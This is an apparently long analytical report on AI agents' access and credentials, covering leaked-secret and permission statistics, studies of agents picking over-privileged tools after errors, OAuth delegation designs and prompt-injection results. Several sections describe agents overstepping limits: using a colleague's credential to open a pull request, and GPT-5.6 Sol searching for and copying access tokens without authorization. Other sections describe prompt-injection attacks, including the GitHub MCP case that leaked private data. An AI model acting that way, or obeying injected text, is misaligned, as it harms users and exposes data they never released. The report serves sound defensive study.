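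Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. (One heading in the report gives this as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, which would be a far larger number.) For credentials confirmed in 2025, the share was 77%. These are different sets of credentials, but the figures suggest that most owners who don't cancel a leaked key fairly soon never cancel it. Cloudflare's four missed credentials fit this pattern, although their case is unusual because someone later explained what had happened to them.

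An AI office assistant reads a company's internal documents, and GitGuardian found exposed secrets more often in private systems than on public GitHub. At least one secret appeared in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. In 28% of incidents, the secret appeared only outside code, in places such as Slack messages, Jira tickets and Confluence pages. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) reports that 43% of exposed secrets were outside code repositories among customers of Entro, another company that finds and manages secrets. Entro includes build system logs, which may explain part of the difference. Customers of such companies may be unusually careful, or they may have bought the product because they had a problem.

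GitGuardian also analyzed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. It reports the share of machines holding more than ten secrets as 44% on its website but about 30% in the text of its full report; the numbers in its chart support 44%. Of the machines, 59% were automated build systems rather than personal computers.

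A coding agent on one of these machines could often open the same files as the malware. This is the best available count of the credentials an agent might find after its own credential lets it in, which is the second round of the reach calculation. But it covers only machines that installed a malicious package, and nobody has published what each secret opened.

### Ten machine identities per person, or forty thousand

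Security companies often compare the number of machine identities, such as service accounts, keys and tokens, with the number of people. The lowest ratio below is from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), and the next lowest is from the identity company Veza (2025). Entro's ratio is much higher. The highest is from the cloud security company Sysdig and appears in Digitalisation World's *Machine identities outnumber humans 40,000 to 1*. Two more are from successive editions of one survey, CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026).

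| Source | Machine identities per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 10 | Cloud systems it assessed |
| Veza, 2025 | 17 | Its customers' systems |
| CyberArk, 2025 | More than 80 | Survey |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | 109 | Survey of 2,930 managers and executives |
| Entro (Cabra), 2025 | 144 | Its customers' systems |
| Sysdig (Digitalisation World), 2025 | 40,000 | Its customers' cloud systems |

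The highest figure is 4,000 times the lowest, so these companies can't be measuring the same thing. One may count each service account once, while another counts every key the account has ever had. Sysdig's customers run software in containers, 60% of which last a minute or less, and a count that includes these containers' identities could grow almost without limit.

The survey ratio is also doubtful because many respondents were probably guessing. According to Palo Alto Networks, the 109 machine identities per person include 79 AI agents, which would give a company with 1,000 employees 79,000 agents. But when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran a survey for the identity company Strata, 58% of organizations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents in total. The Alliance thought the answers reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent. A figure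 of 79 would also leave only 30 other machine identities per person, well under half of the previous year's ratio. Those other identities would have dropped steeply in a year, unless most of the identities in the earlier ratio were already agents.

Researchers nevertheless now cite these numbers as established facts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) opens its abstract with the ratio of 80 to 1 and gives 144 to 1 in its glossary, without reconciling the two.

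An agent's reach depends much more on which account it uses than on how many others exist. In Veza's data, 0.01% of machine identities controlled 80% of cloud permissions. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* gives the number as 2,188 identities and says they controlled 80% of cloud "resources", a slightly different claim. Either way, an agent with a typical machine account would reach very little, while one with any of those 2,188 could reach a large part of its company's cloud. Entro similarly found that 5.5% of its customers' machine identities on Amazon's cloud had administrator privileges.

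### Permissions that go unused

The newest large measurement comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Oso sells software for controlling permissions and produced the report with Cyera, a data security company. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive records available to them. The report also found that 31% of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

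The 4% figure includes many people who never opened the application. Companies often give everyone an account in one that only a few departments use. Workers who did something in an application used 17% of their permissions, which is a better guide to what an active employee's assistant would inherit.

Oso's definition also leaves out the excess that matters most for the sales manager. Under that definition, a worker who reads one document has fully used her permission to read documents, however many others she could have opened. The sales manager's assistant would likewise fully use its permission to read mail by searching six years of it for one thread. The figure for records opened comes closer to describing her situation because it compares individual items.

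Some unused permissions are still needed. An accountant may need last year's books only once a year, and a 90-day window would usually miss that use. Sonrai Security sells a product that blocks unused cloud permissions until someone asks for them, and its *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reports that customers make an average of six such requests every 90 days. If that is typical, companies could remove most unused access with little disruption, though those that expected problems probably wouldn't have bought the product.

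Sonrai found that 92% of identities with sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days. The title of its article misstates this result, which measures the share of identities, not permissions. The article also applies the 92% to all 11,000 identities at a hypothetical company, including those that never had a sensitive permission.

Microsoft published figures on permission use in cloud infrastructure years before Oso, which believes its research is the first on how people use permissions in practice. Oso's research may still be the first for ordinary business applications. Microsoft's 2023 report, based on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities used 1% of the permissions they had. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the figure at 2%, using data on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. The rise from 1% to 2% to Oso's 4% doesn't show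 an improvement, because the companies looked at different systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) still cites a figure of 1% from one vendor's analysis of several clouds, apparently Microsoft's.

Estimates for software accounts vary much more. Entro reported that 97% of machine identities had excessive privileges, according to Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities*. For the first half of 2025, Entro put the share at nearly 9%, but only for identities on Amazon's cloud. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test software, had more privileges than they needed. A single unneeded permission may count as excessive in one study but not in another. These figures don't settle whether a typical service account has too much access.

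Only one of these counts concerns AI directly. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services could take on. A role here is a set of permissions that a program can adopt when needed. The 18% includes any organization with at least one such role, whether or not an agent used it. The figure covers only one cloud provider, so it is probably too low for AI systems in general, but it is far below what managers report in surveys.

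### Two older measurements of what one account opens

Academic researchers have traced access from one account to the next, which none of these vendors' counts does. In the 2009 study *Heat-ray*, Dunagan and colleagues graphed the paths that an identity snowball attack could take from one machine to the next in an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. Their software proposed a small number of changes that would break the graph into pieces, and it learned which changes were practical from administrators' decisions to accept or reject them.

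Heat-ray let administrators cut by 96% the number of machines from which someone could start a large-scale attack of this kind. This is encouraging for a company that wants to limit an agent's reach, because it suggests that a few connections create most of the danger, as the key in the old mail attachment did at the invented company. But the result comes from one organization, at a time when most systems ran on its own network, and the graph included no OAuth grants or outside vendors.

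Many websites let people log in with a personal account from a large identity provider such as Facebook. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh, Checkoway and colleagues (2018) tested what someone who had hijacked such an account could do at 95 major websites and mobile services. They showed that an intruder could keep long-term control of the victim's accounts there, and that most services gave the victim no adequate way to end that control.

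The 2018 paper proposed a "single sign-off", a way to cancel access at every connected service at once. Its results are old, and workplace administrators can do more than private users can. Still, Salesloft ran into the problem the paper described, that revoking access at one service can leave access at others intact. When it revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens in 2025, the mail tokens kept working.

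### What security managers report

Many of the percentages in articles about agents' access come from two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. The first, *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security*, ran online in August and September 2025 and received 383 responses from IT and security professionals. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing machine identities, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, according to SecurityBrief US. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

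The best-known result is that 78% of organizations have no "documented and formally adopted" policies for creating or removing AI identities, as reported in Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*. The subheading of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release shortened this to a lack of policies, but the 78% could include companies that handle agents carefully under an unwritten rule or have a draft policy awaiting approval. On a more practical question, only a little over 16% said they did not track the creation of new AI identities.

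The press release also says that 92% are "not confident" that their older identity systems can manage the risks of AI and machine identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's own summary says that 12% were highly confident of preventing attacks through machine identities and that even fewer had high confidence in their older systems. Both statements can be true if the 92% includes everyone who was only moderately confident, which would be a much milder result than "not confident" suggests. SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities* reports that 51% cited unclear ownership and excessive access as major problems, though this figure may combine two separate answers.

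The second survey asked more directly about agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, commissioned it. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, and 79% agreed that agents create access pathways that are difficult to monitor.

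These answers, including the 74%, are opinions and don't come from comparing agents' permissions with their work. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 15% of the respondents said their organizations had no agents in production, so if they answered this question too, about 34 of the 228 were judging agents without having any in production. People also tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, so a statement that agents need more access than they get might also have found plenty of support.

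The same survey also asked what organizations do, which respondents are better placed to know. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 43% use shared or generic service accounts for agents and that 31% said agents sometimes operate under a person's identity. SecurityBrief US reports that 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. A third were unsure how often anyone replaced agents' credentials. Yet 57% had moderate or high confidence in how they limited agents' identities. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% had that confidence and also believed that agents often get too much access.

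The headline's wording again differs from that of the survey answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* (2026) says that 68% can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, while Security Point Break says that they can't do so "very clearly". A respondent who could usually tell the two apart would be part of the 68% only under the "very clearly" wording.

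If a survey asks about "confirmed or suspected" incidents, an unexplained alert counts as much as a proven theft. Security Management (2026) reports on two large 2026 surveys that asked about identity-related breaches in the previous 12 months. Palo Alto Networks found that 90% of organizations had suffered one, while Sophos, which surveyed 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders, found 71%. Chance can't explain a 19-point difference between samples this large, so the two groups of respondents, or their ideas of a breach, must have differed.

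Permiso's *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026) reports an even larger swing, from 93% of organizations with comprehensive visibility into their identities in 2024 to 46% in 2025. A change in the question, the respondents or their mood seems a more likely cause than half of companies losing track of their own accounts within a year, though Permiso treats the drop as a real loss of visibility.

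Self-selection is a bigger weakness in the Alliance's surveys than sample size. If the samples were random, the 74% from 228 people would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 78% from 383 people would have one of about 4. But people choose whether to answer an online survey about identity security, and those who are worried about it have more reason to. The margins of error don't account for this, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it. A company that pays for a survey and helps write it can also choose which problems it covers, even if nobody alters the answers.

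### Oversight on paper

Managers are more confident that they could stop an agent than their own answers justify. In the survey by Palo Alto Networks, 91% believed they could rapidly contain a compromised agent, but the share applying controls such as monitoring an agent's behavior or revoking its credentials ranged from 36% to 45%, depending on the control and the kind of agent. In the Alliance's survey for Strata, 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents, and 28% could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems (Strata, 2026). A company that can do neither would have trouble knowing which credential to revoke.

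In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 11% of respondents said their organization automatically blocks an agent's action when it goes beyond the agent's permitted scope. Another 38% said the action requires a person's approval, which also stops it if the approval has to come first, and 24% said someone only has to log it. The survey's headline finding was that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, which presumably means they had found agents nobody had registered.

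Answers also varied with seniority. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 54% of top executives thought their organization was completely effective at continuously limiting access to what each job requires, while 61% of practitioners disagreed. The practitioners are probably closer to the truth. But only 1.4% of the sample, about 41 people, were senior employees who were not managers or executives, so most of these "practitioners" must have been managers.

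### The missing measurement

Counts and surveys are most consistent on static and shared credentials. Skverer found static keys in 53% of open-source MCP servers, and 44% of the organizations in the Strata survey relied on static API keys for their agents. One figure is a share of servers and the other a share of organizations, and neither method is strong, but the methods have different faults and both suggest that static keys are common. There is also good evidence that people have far more access than they use. Oso and Microsoft both found this in usage records, and 96% of the managers in the Palo Alto Networks survey said it was true of their own workforce.

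The evidence that agents have too much access is weaker, because it rests on opinion and on inference from people's permissions. Even if employees use only 4% of their permissions, it does not follow that 96% of an agent's access is excess, because agents may not inherit all of an employee's access. In the Aembit survey, 52% of respondents said agents inherit employees' access at least sometimes, but this is not the share of agents that do. OAuth scopes may also reduce what an agent inherits. To illustrate the danger, Oso describes an agent that takes seconds to open every record a team could reach, but labels this a logical consequence, not a finding.

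Nobody has published the measured reach of a typical deployed agent. The nearest thing is a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, in which a coding assistant connects to GitHub through an MCP server using a common type of personal token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools. If the user had access to 25 repositories, the token would allow roughly 40 × 25 = 1,000 tool-repository combinations, and the task would require two of them. The example is realistic, but Parkinson and colleagues chose it to illustrate a problem, and it doesn't measure how many agents have such a token.

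To measure reach properly, researchers would need a representative sample of working agents, each agent's permissions, and logs of what it used. Identity providers and cloud companies already have much of this data. Microsoft's count of 209 million identities shows that a provider can analyze permissions at scale, and Heat-ray followed access from machine to machine 17 years ago. Stored secrets would be harder to include, because an identity provider's records don't show that a file the agent can read contains a database password, and a company that scans files for passwords usually can't see everything the agent's token gives access to.

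## What agents do with the access they hold

Researchers have also tested whether agents use more powerful tools than their tasks require, whether they pick up credentials that belong to someone else, and whether outsiders can plant text that turns an agent's access against its owner. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a single score for how safely it handles access would be misleading.

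### A more powerful tool than the task needs

Suppose a sales manager asks her AI assistant to correct a customer's phone number. The assistant has one tool that edits a single record and another that can rewrite the whole customer database. Either tool could make the correction, and the database would accept it because the company has authorized both, so the choice between them depends entirely on the model.

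In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice in 544 simulated scenarios, set in fields such as healthcare, education and cloud computing. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three had more authority than the task required, such as the power to skip an approval step or change many records at once. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent could use the normal enrollment system or an administrator's tool that ignored the enrollment rules.

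The researchers made each ordinary tool fail on its first call with a temporary error, such as a message that the service was briefly unavailable, and succeed on any later call. The powerful tools always worked. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted a violation if it used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary tool.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

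Of GPT-5.2's 53 violations, 48 (about 91%) came after an error unrelated to permissions. It chose a powerful tool 5 times as its first action, 13 times after one ordinary tool had failed, and 35 times after two had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make an agent less confident in the ordinary tools. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the agent may be trying whatever it hasn't tried yet.

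The violation rate also depended on the kind of excess authority. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, committed a violation in 45.7% of the scenarios where the powerful tools bypassed a safeguard, and in 13.1% of those where they affected more people or systems than necessary. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. A company that relies on approval steps to contain an agent should therefore be careful about also giving it a tool that skips them.

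Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce violations. The researchers trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both then refused them far more often. But the violation rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This isn't very surprising, since a request to enroll a student isn't harmful.

### What happens after an error

In October 2026, another team, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They noted that the June study's measure excluded any use of a powerful tool after an agent had tried each ordinary tool and seen it fail, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. They therefore also counted every use of a powerful tool and, separately, the uses that were the agent's first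 action.

| Model | June study: violations | October rerun: violations | October rerun: powerful tool as first action | October rerun: powerful tool at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 3.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 2.6% | 87.3% |
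| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 7.9% |

The additional counts show that Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, far more than its 18.0% rate suggests. The five larger models each chose a powerful tool as their first action in at most 3.3% of scenarios. When they used one, it was usually after an ordinary tool had failed.

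It is debatable whether using a powerful tool after three errors is a mistake, because the agent can't be sure that retrying will work, even though the error messages describe temporary faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after the errors and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It therefore completed only 19.9% of the tasks. An employee who can try again in ten minutes would probably prefer this to a forced database change, but one who left the agent working overnight might not.

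Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% in June to 12.9% in the October rerun. In October, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run before it could use a powerful one. The two teams also ran the models differently and presented the tools in a different order. The five larger models ranked the same in both studies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any one percentage.

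Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether telling agents how powerful each tool is makes them behave better, by labeling each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had all failed once. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B's violations fell from 38.4% to 2.9%, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. An instruction therefore doesn't replace limiting an agent's permissions to its task, which takes the choice away from the model.

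### Simulated tools and real ones

The tools in these studies were descriptions with prewritten replies and no real accounts behind them. This helps researchers compare models, because they can keep a scenario the same and change only the error message or the instruction. They can also study a dangerous choice without risking anyone's data.

The scenarios always offered a narrow tool and a broad tool for the same job, and nobody knows how often deployed agents have both. A carefully configured agent might have only the narrow tool, while a carelessly configured one might have only a database login with full rights, which leaves it no narrower option. Because the tools were simulated, the scenarios also can't show whether a real system would have blocked the action or what damage the action would have done.

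Errors were also far more common than in a normal office, since every ordinary tool failed on its first call. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model in the October rerun, used a powerful tool in 87.7% of scenarios with these errors and 6.1% without them. If errors affected 2% of an agent's tasks, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the agent otherwise behaved as it did in the test, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 87.7 + 0.98 × 6.1, or about 7.7%. The headline rate therefore depends heavily on how often tools fail. The October rerun tested only three small models without errors.

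Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used environments in which the agent's commands actually ran. Training reduced their small model's rate of excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79% and raised the share of test runs it completed safely from 64.36% to 98.48%. The initial error rate is far below what the June study found for small models, but the two teams used different tasks and counted different events. In Yang and colleagues' study, training aimed at this specific problem lowered Qwen3-8B's violations from 64.9% to 27.0%. Both teams tested their models on new tasks similar to the training tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on other kinds of tasks.

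Goel ran a smaller experiment with GPT-5.1. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent used a command line for a job that required only reading and writing files. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. In another scenario, the agent's commands ran in an environment that contained secrets, and all ten runs exposed them. When Goel removed the secrets beforehand, none of the ten runs did. The second result is more useful in practice because removing secrets doesn't depend on improving the model's judgment.

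### Using someone else's credential

An agent whose own credential stops working faces a similar obstacle, but it may be able to get around it by using another person's account. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested this in November with 100 real sessions in which programmers had worked with a coding agent. They stopped each session partway and had a different model continue it. They did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3.

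A fourth model played the programmer and wrote the computer's responses. The simulated programmer asked the agent to upload its work and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. The agent's credential didn't work, but a nearby file held a valid one belonging to a named colleague.

The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, but there were so few cases that the difference between models could be chance. In one DeepSeek run, the agent considered that switching accounts might be risky, switched anyway, and opened the pull request in the colleague's name. The simulated programmer objected and asked whether the agent could close it. The agent then used the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

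In a real project, the records would have shown the colleague opening and closing a pull request she knew nothing about. This is worse than the misattribution that occurs when an agent uses its own user's login, because the colleague never gave the agent any access.

The rate of 1 to 6 in 100 covers all sessions, including multiple runs in which the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. Nobody knows how many of the 100 sessions gave the agent an opportunity to misuse it, so the rate of misuse among agents that found the credential is unknown. If 60 sessions did, six uses would be a rate of 10%, and if only 12 did, it would be 50%.

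The measurement seems fairly sound. A language model judged whether each agent had used the credential, and a person who reviewed ten of the 300 runs without seeing the model's verdicts reached the same verdict every time. The judge was from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's score. A separate scan flagged only two of the 300 runs in which the agent seemed unsure whether it was in a test. Agents don't always state such suspicions, but there is little sign that they behaved better because they thought they were being tested.

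OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in July, describes a case at OpenAI's own offices that involved real credentials. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running on a remote machine, but the job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden stores of credentials on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorized it to look for credentials or move them.

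The report doesn't say whose tokens they were. Even if they belonged to the user, Sol used them in a way the user hadn't approved. Sol's use of them was also a real example of the later rounds in the reach calculation, which depend on stored credentials. If the copied credentials were bearer tokens, anyone with sufficient access to the remote machine could also have used them.

OpenAI's monitoring system detected the case in the company's internal traffic. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than the previous model, GPT-5.5, to take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as uploading credentials to an unapproved service. It says the absolute rates "remain low" and suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains the increase. OpenAI's staff often run the model at its highest effort settings, so the rate among ordinary customers could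 differ.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to be much better in this respect. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that Sol, without the safeguards it has in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after an incident of the same kind, so the result is good evidence that it corrected that failure and weaker evidence about failures it hasn't yet seen. In realistic workplace tests, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, a category that includes excessive access.

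### When outside text directs the agent

In the cases so far, the agent was trying to do what its user wanted. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions that someone else has placed in the text it reads, as in the confused deputy problem. A May 2025 demonstration showed how much one access token can add to the damage.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent that ran on Claude 4 Opus and was connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The demonstration account had one public code repository and several private ones. The researchers, acting as an outsider, filed a problem report containing hostile instructions in the public repository, where anyone can file one. They then acted as the account's owner and asked the agent to look at the open reports. The agent read the hostile report and copied information from the private repositories into the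 public one, including the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Ganesan identifies the root cause as a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. The owner's request didn't require access to private repositories, since anyone can read the reports in a public one. If the token had covered only the public repository, the hostile message could still have misled the agent, but the agent would have had no private information to publish.

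Invariant Labs says GitHub couldn't fix the fault alone because it was not in the code of GitHub's server. It recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and sells a product that can restrict an agent to one repository per session. By default, the application used in the demonstration asks the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow them all.

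In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to and receive from public repositories through its MCP server, to catch passwords, tokens and similar secrets. This would help keep a thief from getting more credentials, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

The demonstration proved that this could happen but not how often it would succeed. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured success rates in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, using GrantBox, a test system they released that March. They connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing email, documents, local files, databases and cloud systems. The servers ran in an isolated environment that the researchers could reset after an attack.

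A language model generated 100 legitimate requests, expected to need between five and six tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. For each legitimate request, the researchers randomly picked five malicious ones to insert into the material the agent would read, which produced 500 attacks for each combination of model and agent design. In one design, the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, while in the other it makes a complete plan before it starts.

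| Model | Attacks that succeeded, deciding step by step | Attacks that succeeded, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models resist attacks, but not DeepSeek-v3. It presumably helped because an inserted request is easier to recognize when it doesn't fit an existing plan. Even when agents planned first, about four in five attacks succeeded. These agents were more likely to hesitate over requests that would destroy data or disrupt infrastructure, and often asked for confirmation.

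Zhang and colleagues measured these rates on agents that had already encountered an attack. They used a language model to give each malicious request a plausible reason, and they tested the models without the filters or permission controls a company might add. GrantBox used real tools, which makes it more realistic than a test with prewritten replies, but the researchers still chose which tools each agent had. The result doesn't show that 90% of deployed agents are vulnerable or that 90% of attacks on companies succeed.

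### Results for newer models

Newer models resist known attacks much better than the GPT-5 generation that Zhang and colleagues tested. OpenAI scores its models on two sets of prompt injections, and a score of 1 presumably means the model resisted every attack. On attacks through connected applications, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. On stronger attacks through search results and other tools, they scored 0.423 and 0.910. Sol therefore still failed about 9% of the time on the harder set, which consists of attacks OpenAI already knew about.

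An attacker who can look for new weaknesses does better. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from an automated attacker it had trained to find them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded directly through the chat, but more succeeded through tools and outside content. An office assistant gets most of its material from these sources.

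A model's resistance to attack can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attackers would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The lower rate of 78.6% after 200 suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and that persistence helped mainly with the others.

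Models released later in 2026 have improved further. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, although it did about as well as earlier Claude models overall on Anthropic's own tests of attacks on agents. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol. Both companies are assessing their own products, but the improvement over several generations of models is too large to dismiss.

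Attacks with a low success rate can still cause many losses, because attackers can easily send more messages. If each of 500 assistants at a hypothetical company reads one hostile message a month, the company receives 6,000 a year. Outsiders would take control of an assistant 5,400 times a year if 90% of the attacks succeeded, and 60 times if 1% did, though a real company would presumably notice and respond well before the sixtieth. A better model reduces the number of successful attacks but not what an outsider can take in each one, which depends on the credential. An assistant with access to six years of mail exposes the same six years whichever model it runs on.

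## Proposals that give the agent its own identity and name its user

The sales manager can open six years of mail, but her company might reasonably want the assistant to open less. The mail service can limit the assistant separately only if it can distinguish the assistant's requests from hers, and it often can't when the assistant impersonates her by using her credential. Most proposals for agent identity therefore start by replacing impersonation with delegation, in which the credential identifies both the manager and the assistant.

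### A token with two names

OAuth already has an extension for this, Token Exchange (RFC 8693). The assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the manager, and can add an actor token, which identifies the assistant. If the server approves, it returns a new token. In simplified form, the contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "company identity provider",
  "aud":   "file store",
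  "sub":   "sales manager",
  "act":   { "sub": "brief-writing assistant" },
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp":   "10:00 today"
}
```

The identity provider ("iss", for issuer) signs the token, and only the file store ("aud", for audience) should accept it. The "sub" (subject) field names the person whose authority the assistant is using, and the "act" (actor) field names the assistant. The last two fields give the permission and the expiry time.

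A file store that reads both the manager's name and the assistant's can apply two sets of rules. Let P(u) be everything the manager may do, P(a) everything the company allows the assistant to do, and T everything the token's scopes cover. The assistant may do only what is in all three, P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ T. If the store reads only the manager's name, it can't apply P(a), and the assistant can do everything in P(u) ∩ T.

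Suppose the manager can open 40,000 files and the token's scope covers them all. The company wants brief-writing agents to stay within a folder of 3,000 contracts, and she can open 2,500 of them. Delegation lets the store limit the assistant to those 2,500 files, while impersonation leaves it with all 40,000. But someone has to write the rule for the assistant, and the store has to enforce it. A store that ignores the "act" field will treat the token as the manager's own.

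The second name also helps an auditor. If a contract disappears, a log that records both names shows whether the manager deleted it herself or the assistant deleted it in her name. South adds that the log can identify the particular running copy of the agent. The log still wouldn't show whether the manager asked for the deletion or the instruction came from a customer's email.

Many ordinary OAuth tokens already identify the client application, so the contrast with impersonation is less sharp than it seems. But a client ID often stands for a whole product, so if 300 employees use the same assistant, all 300 copies may share one ID. South calls such an ID uninformative and doesn't think the ID that MCP clients receive at registration is a robust identity.

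### Three designs from 2025

In January 2025, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed splitting the information among three linked tokens. (Tobin South later led the OpenID Foundation paper as well.) For the sales manager, the process would go like this:

1. She logs in at the identity provider, which issues the usual ID token describing her.
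2. She registers the assistant there, and it gets an agent-ID token with a unique identifier and, optionally, details of its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the assistant may do and for how long.
4. The assistant presents its credentials to a service, which checks that both identities are genuine and that the delegation covers the request.

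In ordinary OAuth, the authorization server issues the token that carries the user's permission. Here the user signs the delegation herself, which is meant to show that she knowingly granted it. Software would presumably sign for her when she clicked a button, so the signature would be stronger evidence that she clicked than that she understood what she was granting.

South and colleagues also want services to be told what an agent can't do. In their example, a physician's text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and provides a record that includes a video. The agent can't process the video, and the physician overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

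The design has ordinary software enforce the agent's limits instead of relying on the model to obey them. A user might write that the agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model would translate this into formal access rules, which the user would check. A hostile email could still persuade the agent to request a financial folder, but the software would deny the request. South and colleagues acknowledge that the user may miss errors in the translation and that attackers could target the translation itself. They leave testing the translation's reliability to later work, so the paper offers a plausible design without evidence of how well it performs.

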